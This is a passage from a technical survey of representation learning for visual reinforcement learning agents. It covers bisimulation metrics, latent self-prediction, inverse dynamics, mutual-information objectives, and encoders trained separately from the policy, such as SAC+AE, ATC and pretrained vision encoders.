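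The argument that reconstruction helps when future tasks are unknown is mainly theoretical. It rests on the fact that a lossless latent is sufficient for any reward. The closest test is Lee and colleagues' experiment with frozen encoders on Atari games, in which pretraining a variational autoencoder helped, but much less than the best decoder-free method. LeWorldModel, which has no decoder, learns without rewards and can be used to pursue any goal that an image can show, so preparing for later tasks does not in itself require a decoder.

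## Training objectives aimed at control

Reward alone usually trains an encoder poorly, so a designer who removes the decoder needs another training objective. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and the results of its search. Other decoder-free objectives use differences in future reward, the predictability of the next latent, or the visible effects of the agent's actions. All of these avoid reconstructing pixels, but each can still lose information the policy needs.

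### Bisimulation metrics

A bisimulation merges only states whose rewards and transitions match exactly, so even a tiny difference in estimated reward keeps two states apart. A bisimulation metric instead measures how much two states differ:

$$d(s_i,s_j) = \max_a \Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big| + c\,W_d\big(P(\cdot|s_i,a),\,P(\cdot|s_j,a)\big)\Big]$$

The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later differences count. $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability between states, and $W_d$ is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance $d$ it is moved. The definition is recursive because $d$ appears on both sides.

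Finding the maximum over actions is hard when actions are continuous, as they are for most robots. The on-policy version therefore compares only what happens under the current policy $\pi$, where $r^\pi$ is the expected reward and $P^\pi$ the distribution of next states:

$$d_\pi(s_i,s_j) = \big|r^\pi_i - r^\pi_j\big| + \gamma\,W_{d_\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot|s_i),\,P^\pi(\cdot|s_j)\big)$$

Take three states and $\gamma = 0.9$. In the state "near", the agent earns a reward of 1 and moves to "end". In "far", it earns nothing and moves to "near". In "end", it earns nothing and stays there. To find the distances, set them all to zero and apply the formula repeatedly:

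| Pair | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near and end | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Far and end | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Near and far | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

A third round leaves the distances unchanged. The distance between "far" and "end" is 0.9 because their rewards are equal and their next states are 1 apart. If "far" led to "near" half the time and to "end" otherwise, the distance would be 0.45, because only half the probability would have to move a distance of 1.

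The difference in value between two states never exceeds their distance under the metric, but it can be much smaller. The states "near" and "far" have values of 1 and 0.9, yet they are the furthest apart because the metric compares rewards step by step. Two images of the same state with different backgrounds have a distance of 0, no matter how many pixels differ.

### Deep Bisimulation for Control

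Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an encoder so that distances between latents match the on-policy metric. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, pairs up recorded steps at random and lowers

$$L = \Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot|\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

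The first term is the sum of absolute differences between the two latents. $\hat P$ is a learned dynamics predictor that outputs a Gaussian over the next latent, and $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which has a simple formula for Gaussians. A bar marks a stopped gradient. If two latents are 3 apart but the rewards and predicted next latents imply a distance of 1, the update moves them closer. The encoder also learns from the value function's loss.

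Zhang and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated robot tasks. SLAC, which learns its latents by reconstruction, generally performed best with plain backgrounds. When coloured circles drifted behind the robot, the new method's returns held steady while the other agents' returns began to fall. With natural video in the background, the new method did substantially better than both SLAC and a version of itself that used a reconstruction loss instead.

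An encoder trained on walking and then frozen also worked for standing and running, whose rewards depend on the same features of the robot's body. Zhang and colleagues point out that it would not work for picking up objects, which have no effect on the reward for walking.

They also tested their agent on a simulated highway drive with five cameras and 20 other vehicles. After 100,000 training steps, it covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic without a representation loss. The version with reconstruction did poorly.

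Freed and colleagues later found that the method did far worse on the Distracting Control Suite than an agent trained by reconstruction.

### How the on-policy metric collapses

Suppose the paddle in the ball game has never caught the ball. Every reward so far is zero, so a distance of zero between every pair of states satisfies the on-policy formula. An encoder that maps every image to the same latent then has a loss of zero.

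Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, work out how strongly the metric depends on varied rewards. If transitions are deterministic and the policy visits states with stable frequencies, the average distance between two visited states is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d_\pi(s_i,s_j)\big] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[|r^\pi_i - r^\pi_j|\big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 on one step in 1,000, the average distance is about 0.2, compared with a maximum possible distance of 100. Collapse can also perpetuate itself, because a policy that cannot locate the ball rarely catches it, so the rewards stay uninformative.

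The original metric avoids this problem because it compares states under every action. Suppose the ball is about to land one column to the left of the paddle in one state and one column to the right in another. Moving right earns 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, so the distance between the two states is greater than zero even if the agent has never made the correct move.

The same pair of states also causes a problem late in training. A perfect policy catches the ball in both states and the round ends, so the rewards are equal and the on-policy distance is 0, even though the states require opposite actions. In Deep Bisimulation for Control, the value function's loss works against merging their representations, because the value of moving right differs between the two states.

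Latents can also spread out without limit. If the dynamics predictor exaggerates the distance between next latents, the target distance grows, and the encoder and predictor can together increase the distances further at every update. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by limiting the length of the latents. To counter collapse, they add a curiosity reward for reaching states that the dynamics predictor gets wrong, and a loss for predicting the agent's action from successive latents.

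They tested these changes on a pole-balancing task with the rewarded range of angles shrunk to 1% of its normal size. With the original method, the latents exploded and the agent failed, but limiting the latents' length was enough for the agent to learn. On a swing-up task with rare rewards and video backgrounds, the original method made no progress. The modified agent learned, but its advantage over plain soft actor-critic was mainly that it started learning earlier.

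### Latent self-prediction

An encoder can also learn by predicting its own next output. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, gave an early theoretical account of this approach, which combines latent prediction with reward prediction. For deterministic transitions, the loss is

$$L = \big\|\hat P(z,a) - z'\big\| + \big|r - \hat R(z,a)\big|$$

Let $\epsilon_P$ and $\epsilon_R$ be the largest values of the two terms over all states and actions. For any policy whose value changes by at most $K$ per unit of latent distance,

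$$\big|Q^\pi(s_1,a) - Q^\pi(s_2,a)\big| \;\le\; K\,\|z_1 - z_2\| + \frac{2(\epsilon_R + \gamma K \epsilon_P)}{1-\gamma}$$

If both errors are zero, two states with the same latent have the same action values. Under similar smoothness conditions, latent distance also gives an upper bound on the bisimulation metric, so states with nearby latents behave similarly.

The first term alone permits collapse, because a latent that is the same for every observation is perfectly predictable. Training can drift towards that solution, since shrinking every latent to a tenth of its size cuts the error to a tenth without improving the predictions.

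Reward prediction is a weak safeguard when rewards are rare, as in the ball-in-cup task. If the reward is 1 on one step in 1,000 and 0 on the rest, always predicting 0 gives an average error of 0.001 but a largest error of 1. The guarantee above depends on the largest error, whereas training lowers the average. Gelada and colleagues also derive a version for average errors, but it is weak for states the policy rarely visits.

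In a synthetic environment, DeepMDP's two losses competed, and training spent a long time in poor solutions before reaching a good latent representation. On Atari games, adding these losses to an existing agent greatly improved its scores. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, DeepMDP needed a reconstruction loss to work at that scale.

Several remedies now make the decoder unnecessary in many tasks. One computes the target $z'$ with a target network, a second encoder whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first's. Another stops the gradient at the target:

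$$L = \big\|\hat P(z,a) - \operatorname{sg}(z')\big\|^2$$

The encoder can then no longer lower the loss by moving the next latent towards the prediction. A constant encoder still has zero loss under both remedies, but training is less likely to reach it. Redundancy reduction and the SIGReg term in LeWorldModel penalise a constant latent directly.

### Dreamer-CDP and R2-Dreamer

Two papers from March 2026 apply these remedies to DreamerV3. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, remove the decoder and train the recurrent network to predict the encoder's next output $u_{t+1}$, a continuous vector that the model computes before it samples its discrete latent. The loss is the negative cosine of the angle between prediction and target:

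$$L_{\text{CDP}} = -\sum_t \cos\big(\operatorname{sg}(u_{t+1}),\,\hat u_{t+1}\big)$$

The score depends only on the vectors' direction, so shrinking them doesn't improve it, but it would still be perfect if all outputs pointed the same way. To prevent this collapse, Hauri and Zenke stop the gradient at the target and give the predictor a higher learning rate than the encoder. Theory suggests that such training avoids collapse if the predictor stays close to optimal as the encoder changes.

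The agent was tested for a million steps on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with rare rewards. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements, so raising the success rate on one achievement from 0% to 1% of episodes increases the score more than raising another from 90% to 100%.

| Agent | Crafter score (%) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 ± 1.6 | 11.7 ± 1.9 |
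| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2 ± 2.1 | 9.8 ± 0.4 |
| Dreamer-CDP, no reward gradients | 12.7 ± 1.6 | not given |
| Dreamer-CDP, no loss on predicting discrete latents | 6.3 ± 1.9 | not given |
| Dreamer-CDP, no $L_{\text{CDP}}$ | 3.2 ± 1.2 | not given |
| MuDreamer | 7.3 ± 2.6 | 5.6 ± 1.6 |
| DreamerPro | 4.7 ± 0.5 | not given |

Hauri and Zenke conclude that their agent matches Dreamer. It does on the Crafter score, where its small advantage could be due to chance. But it collected less reward than Dreamer, and this difference is larger relative to the variation between runs. The ablations gave a clearer result: with neither a decoder nor $L_{\text{CDP}}$, the agent hardly learned, even though it still predicted rewards and its own discrete latents.

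Morihira and colleagues chose redundancy reduction for R2-Dreamer. Their loss has the same form as the decorrelation loss that Lee and colleagues used on Atari, but $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between the $i$-th number of the latent, after a linear layer, and the $j$-th number of the encoder's output for the same image. The loss is lowest when matching numbers correlate perfectly and all other pairs are uncorrelated. A number that never varies correlates with nothing, so it adds 1 to the loss. The agent therefore does not need the randomly shifted images that many other decoder-free agents use to prevent collapse. When Morihira and colleagues removed those shifts from DreamerPro, DreamerPro's performance fell almost to that of a Dreamer with no image objective.

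R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 standard control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. It took 4.4 hours to complete a million steps of a walking task on one graphics card, compared with 7.0 hours for DreamerV3 in the same code base and 6.6 hours for the official version. R2-Dreamer's clearest advantage was in the test with shrunken objects. To see what its policy relied on there, Morihira and colleagues hid parts of the Reacher image and measured how the policy responded. R2-Dreamer's policy was sensitive mainly to the tiny target, while the other agents' policies responded to more diffuse areas.

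The R2-Dreamer paper reports no tests with moving backgrounds, though it expects the method to cope with them. There is some reason to doubt this, because self-prediction gives a model no incentive to discard irrelevant but predictable features, such as the grids that caused DreamerPro to fail.

### Inverse dynamics

Inverse dynamics means predicting the action from the observations before and after it. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, use this as their only protection against collapse:

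$$L = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat a_t - a_t\|^2$$

If the latent is constant, the best guess is the average action, and the error is the variance of the actions. In the ball game, where the moves −1, 0 and 1 are equally common, that error is 2/3. Lowering it requires a latent that encodes the paddle's position before and after the move.

The paper's triangle experiment shows how much the available actions determine what the latent contains. A lopsided triangle moves and turns at random on a plain canvas, so its position and orientation are visible in every image. Ivashkov and colleagues trained one model with no actions, one whose actions set the change in position, and one whose actions set both the change in position and the turn. Anything the actions did not set still changed at random. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained a decoder on its latents, solely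 to show what the latents contained.

Three encoders received the same kind of images, but the available actions differed. With no actions, the latent collapsed and the decoder produced the same blurred average every time. When the actions controlled position, the decoder produced a round blur in the right place, because the latent had lost the orientation. When they controlled both position and orientation, it produced a sharp triangle pointing the right way.

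In a similar test with two dots, one controlled by the actions and the other moving at random, the latents varied in only two directions, which matches the two coordinates of the controlled dot. The random dot was both uncontrollable and unpredictable, so the test does not show which property led the encoder to drop it.

The latents also worked for planning towards a goal image. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the planner succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% when SIGReg replaced the inverse-dynamics loss. The two methods performed about equally on three two-dimensional tasks. The comparison may favor the new method because Ivashkov and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ separately for each task, from 0.1 to 30, but kept the weight of SIGReg fixed. They also had the models predict from a single latent, whereas LeWorldModel normally uses three on the cube task.

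Performance depends heavily on $\lambda$. The value that worked best in the two-room task reduced planning performance in Reacher to a nearly random level.

Encoders trained with inverse dynamics can capture less about objects that the agent moves only indirectly. In Push-T, a linear probe explained 66% of the variance in the block's orientation when the encoder was trained with inverse dynamics, compared with 93% when it was trained with SIGReg. The agent can turn the block only by pushing it, so many of its actions leave the orientation unchanged. The encoder also processes one image at a time, so it cannot represent velocity.

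Other methods predict an action from observations several steps apart. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) argues that the designer must choose the number of steps, and that a poor choice can make the representation miss information needed for control.

### A latent that satisfies its objective and halves the return

All of these objectives might seem safe if the encoder were large enough and training went perfectly. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, show that some are not. Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, is the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. They examine three objectives, each of which trains the latent $Z$ to maximise one such quantity:

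| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Sufficient for control? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | $I(Z_{t+1};\, Z_t, A_t)$ | Yes, for any reward |
| State-only | $I(Z_{t+k};\, Z_t)$ | Not always |
| Inverse | $I(A_t;\, Z_{t+k}\,\vert\,Z_t)$ | Not always |

The forward objective resembles latent self-prediction with built-in protection against collapse, since a constant latent contains no information. The state-only objective leaves out the action. Many contrastive methods use a version of it, including Augmented Temporal Contrast, which trains an encoder separately from the policy.

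Their counterexample to the state-only objective has four states, pictured here as two corridors and two rooms, one of which holds a reward. Each corridor has two buttons, one leading to each room, but the buttons are swapped between the corridors. From either room, one button leads to the first corridor and the other to the second. The training data come from an agent that presses buttons at random.

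All four places are then equally common, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next place. Knowing the current place leaves two equally likely next places, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The current place therefore provides 1 bit of information about the next.

If the two corridors are merged into one latent, the next latent is "corridor" half the time and each room a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 1.5 bits. A room always leads to "corridor", which leaves no uncertainty, while the corridor leads to one of two rooms, which leaves 1 bit. Knowing the current latent therefore reduces the uncertainty from 1.5 bits to an average of 0.5 bits, so it again provides 1 bit of information.

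The merged latent thus maximizes the state-only objective. But it no longer identifies the agent's corridor, so the agent finds the reward only half the time, and its return falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The forward objective, which also includes the action, does reflect this loss, falling from 2 bits with separate latents to 1 bit with the merged one.

In a similar counterexample for the inverse objective, an agent can merge two states and still identify every action. Requiring the latent to predict the current reward does not help if both states have the same reward.

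Rakelly and colleagues then tested all three objectives on a game where a paddle catches falling fruit, which is almost identical to the ball game. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and trained a policy on its latents. With the inverse objective, the policy learned more slowly and reached a lower return. A decoder trained to locate the fruit from these latents made large errors. The agent does not control the fruit, so the inverse objective did little to train the encoder to represent it.

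In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so under random play its current state does not help predict its future state. With the state-only objective, predictions of the gripper's state from the latent were no better than chance. The forward objective worked in both games, and its advantage over the objectives that failed grew when the background had coloured circles that changed at every step.

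The planning tests in *Sensorimotor World Models* could not have revealed the problem with the fruit, because the agent can control everything relevant to the tasks. In all four, the goal is to move the agent, or something it can move, to a given position.

### Comparing the objectives

Replacing reconstruction changes which information is at risk. In the ball game with a film of moving leaves behind it, the definitions above imply the following:

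| Objective | Keeps the paddle? | Keeps the ball? | Keeps the leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | If there is room | If there is room | Yes |
| Bisimulation over all actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| On-policy bisimulation before the first catch | No | No | No |
| Latent self-prediction, protected against collapse | If there is room | If there is room | The predictable part |
| Inverse dynamics | Yes | No | No |

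In a fully observed problem, an encoder with enough capacity can learn to reconstruct observations without losing information the policy needs. Inverse dynamics, which trains the encoder to predict the action from consecutive observations, has no such guarantee. Even a large encoder may omit the position of a ball that matters to the task, because storing it does not help predict the action. But capacity is always limited in practice, and inverse dynamics does not use it on irrelevant details such as moving leaves.

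Bisimulation over all actions does best in the table, but it is the hardest objective to compute, and the practical version depends on rewards the agent may not have found yet. One way around the missing rewards is to add an inverse-dynamics loss, as Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong do. That loss can keep the paddle in the latent before the first catch, and once rewards vary, the bisimulation loss can add the ball.

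However, combining objectives does not always work. MuDreamer predicts both the agent's actions and its values, yet its score on Crafter was less than half of Dreamer-CDP's. Hauri and Zenke suggest that actions in that game provide too weak a training signal.

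## Training the encoder separately from the policy

Whatever objective an encoder has, its designer must also decide whether the losses of the policy and the value function may change it. In end-to-end training, they do. Decoupling blocks their gradients, so the encoder learns only from its own objective and the policy has to work with the latents that result. Let $L_{\text{enc}}$ be the encoder's objective, which may be reconstruction or anything else. With the stop-gradient function sg, joint and decoupled training differ as follows:

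$$\text{joint:}\;\; L_{\text{RL}}(z) + \lambda L_{\text{enc}}(z) \qquad\qquad \text{decoupled:}\;\; L_{\text{RL}}(\operatorname{sg}(z)) + L_{\text{enc}}(z)$$

Training the encoder separately removes the need for the weight $\lambda$, because the two losses no longer update the same encoder parameters. The Dreamer agents also train their encoder separately from the policy, although gradients from the reward predictor normally reach the encoder.

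### Arguments for and against

A large vision network learns slowly from reward alone, whereas an encoder trained separately from the policy can start learning from any images the agent has. If the encoder's training objective doesn't use the reward, the same encoder may also work for several tasks.

Decoupling can also make training more stable. Early value estimates are mostly wrong and change constantly, and in end-to-end training their gradients keep changing the encoder and therefore the policy's input. Freezing the encoder prevents this. If the encoder keeps learning from its own objective, the policy's input still shifts, but not because of errors in the value estimates.

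The argument against decoupling is that the encoder's training doesn't favour the information the task requires. In the wallpaper room, a decoupled autoencoder with a 4-bit latent stores the wallpaper and omits the lamp, and policy training cannot recover it. If the value function's gradient reached the encoder, the encoder could lower the value loss by storing the lamp. The images the policy collects still carry some information about the task, as in DreamerV2, but this doesn't help if the important object is small in every image.

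### Early two-stage systems

Lange and Riedmiller (2010), in *Deep Learning of Visual Control Policies*, trained an agent to find its way around walls to a goal in a square area six metres wide. Each step covers one metre and costs a reward of 1. The agent receives a noisy image of 30 by 30 pixels, which an autoencoder compresses into two numbers. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent explores with its current encoder and policy and stores every image, action and reward.
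2. An autoencoder trains on all the images stored so far.
3. The new encoder converts the stored images into latents.
4. A method called fitted Q-iteration computes action values from these latents, starting from scratch.

The last step recomputes the action values from scratch because a new encoder makes the old ones useless, as Deng and colleagues later found with their retrained video autoencoders. Recomputing them takes no new interaction with the environment. Within 500 episodes, the agent's average reward reached −5.42, less than half a step from the optimum. It did almost as well (−5.53) when a video camera filmed the scene on a computer monitor.

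Lange and Riedmiller also measured how much the latents would improve if a task could change the encoder. They divided the area into 36 tiles and trained a classifier to name the agent's tile from the latent, first with the encoder fixed and then with the classifier's gradient adapting it. They tried two kinds of network:

| Network | Training images | Reconstruction error | Wrong tile, encoder fixed | Wrong tile, encoder adapted |
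|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locally connected | 155 | 27.58 | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| Locally connected | 3,100 | 7.3 | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Convolutional | 775 | 7.8 | 17.3% | 7.6% |
| Convolutional | 3,100 | 6.8 | 11.2% | 0.0% |

The task's gradient removed nearly all the errors with 3,100 images but hardly helped with 155, so the benefit depends on having enough data. A correct label for every image also provides far more information than a reward. In the two middle rows, the encoder with the slightly lower reconstruction error led to more wrong tiles. Even the 19.9% error rate is less serious than it looks, because fewer than 1% of those mistakes were off by more than one tile.

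*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) dropped the separate stage for training the encoder. It trained a single convolutional network with a form of Q-learning to turn raw pixels into action values, and used the same network design for seven Atari games. End-to-end training then became standard practice.

### Frozen encoders for robots with a visible goal

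*Decoupling Feature Extraction from Policy Learning* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2019) returned to separate training for robots that must reach a randomly placed target. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, −1 for hitting an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Each encoder learned a 200-dimensional latent from 20,000 images collected by a random policy, and PPO then trained a policy on the latents. The table gives the average reward per episode on three of the tasks.

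| Input to the policy | Navigation in 2D | Robot arm | Wheeled robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | 234.4 | 4.2 | 243.7 |
| Raw pixels, end to end | 231.5 | 2.6 | 185.2 |
| Untrained random encoder | 208.0 | 4.1 | 201.5 |
| Autoencoder | 192.6 | 3.4 | 230.3 |
| Several objectives, one latent | 183.6 | 2.9 | 216.8 |
| Several objectives, split latent | 232.1 | 3.7 | 237.8 |

Separate training beat end-to-end training on two of these tasks. However, an encoder with random weights had a higher average than the autoencoder on two of the three tasks, and also on a fourth task in which the robot moves in one dimension. Raffin and colleagues suggest that random features work when images are simple enough for them to preserve the necessary information. Gains over end-to-end training on such tasks are therefore weak evidence that training the encoder helped.

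The last two rows use the same three objectives: reconstruction, reward prediction and inverse dynamics. In the split version, inverse dynamics acts on 2 of the latent's 200 numbers and the other objectives act on the remaining 198. On the wheeled robot task, both versions encoded the robot's position almost perfectly, but correlations with the target's two coordinates were only 0.22 and 0.20 with one shared latent, compared with 0.61 and 0.73 with the split. Inverse dynamics doesn't require encoding the target, because the robot can't move it, so applying that objective to the whole latent may have left less information about the target.

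The autoencoder's correlations with the target's coordinates were just as low, at 0.20 and 0.25, yet its policy earned 230.3. A robot can hardly earn that much without locating the target, so the latent must have encoded the target's position in a more entangled form. When Raffin and colleagues varied one number of the latent and decoded the result, both the robot and the target could move.

They also found end-to-end training more sensitive to its settings. The A2C algorithm needed tuning to get decent results from pixels but worked reliably on the separately trained latents. They call this an observation that deserves closer study.

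### SAC+AE

Yarats and colleagues studied what happens as the encoder and the policy are trained progressively more closely together. They started from the finding that soft actor-critic scored much lower when it learned from images than from the true state (33 against 974 on Walker-walk, 121 against 953 on Reacher, and 366 against 836 on the cheetah task).

Yarats and colleagues first tried alternating training. They trained a variational autoencoder on images from a random policy, then trained soft actor-critic on its latents for $N$ steps while the encoder stayed fixed. They then retrained the autoencoder on the newly collected images and repeated the cycle. No gradients passed between the autoencoder and the actor-critic. Results improved the more often the encoder was updated, from never after its initial training ($N = \infty$) to after every policy update ($N = 1$). A plausible reason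 is that a random policy rarely shows a robot in the middle of a stride, so an encoder that stops learning early never trains on the images that matter later. But even at $N = 1$, the agent performed worse than one given the true state. Yarats and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the latents not being optimised for the task.

Letting the policy and value losses also train the encoder, which gives it information about the task, made training unstable, and the agent did worse than with alternating training at $N = 1$. Further experiments identified two causes.

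One problem was noise in the encoder. A variational autoencoder samples its latent, so the same image gives a different latent each time, and the value function has to learn from these shifting inputs. Lowering the regularisation weight $\beta$ reduces the noise, and it also made training more stable and raised returns.

The other cause was the policy's gradient. In soft actor-critic, the policy learns to match a distribution that favours actions with high estimated values:

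$$L_\pi = D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\pi(\cdot|z)\;\Big\|\;\tfrac{1}{Z}\exp\big(Q(z,\cdot)/\alpha\big)\Big), \qquad z = \phi(o)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how random the policy is, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy and the value function share the encoder, so an update to $\phi$ that lowers this loss also changes the values $Q(z,\cdot)$ that the policy is trained to match. Blocking the policy's gradient at the encoder improved results considerably. This loses little because the target distribution depends on the task only through $Q$, and the value function's gradient still reaches the encoder.

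The repaired agent, SAC+AE, has a deterministic autoencoder. Two penalties replace the regularising effect of the variational version, one on the size of the latent and one on the decoder's weights $\theta$:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_z\|z\|^2 + \lambda_\theta\|\theta\|^2$$

On six control tasks, SAC+AE roughly matched SLAC and Dreamer's predecessor PlaNet, which both learn models of how the latent changes over time.

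The success of SAC+AE is evidence against training the encoder completely separately from the policy, at least for an autoencoder. However, SAC+AE also lacks the encoder noise of the alternating agent, so some of its improvement over that agent may come from removing the noise rather than from the value function's gradient.

Yarats and colleagues then added coloured balls behind the robots that bounced off each other and the edges of the image. PlaNet and SLAC did far worse than before, while SAC+AE was largely unaffected. Their explanation is that PlaNet and SLAC have to predict how the balls will move, whereas SAC+AE only has to reconstruct the current frames. However, a few balls are a milder distraction than the natural video backgrounds that lowered returns in other tests of reconstruction.

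SAC+AE also provides some evidence that encoders can be reused. Agents that started with an encoder trained on walking learned to stand and to run much better than agents that started with an untrained one. That encoder had learned partly from the reward for walking, so the test does not show how well a fully decoupled encoder would transfer.

### Augmented Temporal Contrast

Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*, replaced reconstruction with a contrastive objective and got a much better result from full separation. Their method, Augmented Temporal Contrast (ATC), trains an encoder to recognise which two observations come from nearby moments. It uses neither rewards nor actions:

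- The encoder turns a randomly shifted observation $o_t$ into a latent, and a linear layer compresses the latent into a short code $c_t$.
- A small network $h$ moves the code forward in time, giving $p_t = h(c_t) + c_t$.
- A slowly updated copy of the encoder and the linear layer turns the observation $k$ steps later, also randomly shifted, into a target code $\bar c_{t+k}$.

A learned matrix $W$ scores how well each prediction matches each target. For a batch of $B$ pairs, where $\bar c_i$ is the correct target for $p_i$, the loss is

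$$L_{\text{ATC}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp(p_i^\top W \bar c_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(p_i^\top W \bar c_j)}$$

With 512 pairs, an encoder that gives every image the same latent does no better than guessing, so its loss is $\ln 512$, or about 6.2. An encoder that matches the pairs perfectly has a loss close to zero, so the objective itself discourages collapse. A feature lowers the loss if it helps to tell the pairs apart, even if it covers few pixels.

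Stooke and colleagues first trained the encoder alongside the policy, but updated it without gradients from the policy or value losses. Returns roughly matched or exceeded those of end-to-end training in all six DeepMind Control tasks they tested. The clearest gain was in a pole-balancing task that gives no reward until the pole is upright, which the agent mastered much sooner. On the cheetah task, the encoder needed two updates for every policy update to keep up.

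Separate training had a similar advantage in three-dimensional mazes and in a game of laser tag. In laser tag, a random player often sees opponents but rarely hits one, so the agent trained end to end never scored, while the agent with the separate encoder learned to play. In one maze task the goal was rarely visible, and separate training fell slightly behind. It overtook end-to-end training once the encoder trained more often on images from rewarding stretches of play. The encoder still received no gradient from the reward, but the reward now influenced which images it learned from.

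The separate encoder matched end-to-end training in only five of eight Atari games, and it was clearly worse in Breakout and Space Invaders. Maps of where the encoders responded most strongly suggest why it did worse in Breakout. A weak version of the encoder relied heavily on the paddle to tell images apart. The ball matters at least as much to a player, but if the paddle's position is enough to match most pairs, the loss does little to make the encoder represent the ball. Stooke and colleagues made matching harder by filling each batch with short sequences of successive moments. With these sequences and random shifts, the encoder responded most strongly near the ball, as an encoder trained end to end did, and agents scored better.

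Most encoders picked the correct match from hundreds of candidates more than 90% of the time, but this accuracy did not correlate strongly with returns on the task. Random shifts often lowered accuracy but raised returns. Accuracy on a decoupled objective can therefore predict policy performance as poorly as reconstruction error does.

In the control tasks, "fully detached" describes only the convolutional layers, which make up the whole of the separate encoder. They output a 7 by 7 grid with 32 numbers in each cell, or 1,568 in all. The policy compresses these to 50 numbers with its own layer, which learns from reward. The policy can therefore discard irrelevant features, whereas the policy in the alternating experiment by Yarats and colleagues received a latent that the autoencoder had already compressed to 50 numbers.

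### The same separation with different objectives

A second experiment by Stooke and colleagues isolates the effect of the encoder's training objective. They recorded play by partly trained agents, trained encoders on these recordings with different objectives, froze the encoders, and trained a policy on top of each encoder. The recordings and the design of the policy network were the same for every objective.

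One of the methods compared with ATC was a variational autoencoder trained to reconstruct a slightly later observation instead of the current one, because this delay improved its results. In all four DeepMind Control tasks, policies learned at least as well from ATC's latents as from the autoencoder's. ATC was also the only objective that matched or beat end-to-end training in all four. ATC was then compared on four Atari games with objectives that included the delayed autoencoder and inverse dynamics, and only ATC matched end-to-end training in Gravitar and Breakout.

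All of these encoders were trained separately from the policy, so the choice of objective determined whether each was good enough. Despite its results, ATC can still fail on some tasks because it leaves out the agent's actions, which makes it vulnerable to Rakelly and colleagues' two-corridor counterexample.

*CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020), a related method, did less well when its encoder was trained separately. Its contrastive loss matches two random crops of the same stack of frames, with no gap in time, and the encoder is normally trained with the value function's gradient as well. When Srinivas and colleagues stopped that gradient before the convolutional layers, the agent still learned nearly optimal policies on most control tasks but did much worse on the cheetah task. ATC matched end-to-end training on the cheetah task with extra encoder updates, so either the time gap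 or the additional training could explain the difference.

Srinivas and colleagues also point out that a separate objective may be unnecessary when rewards are plentiful, since optimising the rewards directly is likely to work better. Two other methods, RAD and DrQ, feed randomly altered images straight to the reinforcement learning algorithm without a contrastive loss, and both scored higher than CURL. An objective that ignores reward is more useful when rewards are scarce or when one encoder has to serve several tasks. Stooke and colleagues tested such reuse by training one ATC encoder on recordings from four control tasks and freezing it. The frozen encoder worked at least as well as end-to-end training in four new tasks. The same approach gave mixed results in Atari games, which look very different from one another.

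### Encoders trained on large image collections

A designer can also use an encoder already trained on millions of photographs. This is an extreme form of decoupling, since neither the agent's rewards nor its images influence the encoder. Such encoders have often helped agents without a world model learn faster or cope with visual changes.

Pre-trained encoders have helped world-model agents less. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) put frozen encoders into two such agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, the second of which has no decoder. The encoders included CLIP, trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, trained on images alone. A trainable linear layer connected each encoder to the rest of the agent. On ten tasks involving simulated robots and navigation, agents that learned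 their own encoders from scratch in most cases learned at least as quickly as those with frozen encoders. They also generally did better when colours, sizes or objects differed from those in training.

Schneider and colleagues also tested autoencoders trained on images from the tasks themselves. Agents with these frozen encoders still did worse than agents that learned from scratch, so unfamiliar images cannot be the only problem. DreamerV3 also trains its encoder to reconstruct images, but it trains the encoder to predict rewards and future latents at the same time, and the training images change as the policy improves.

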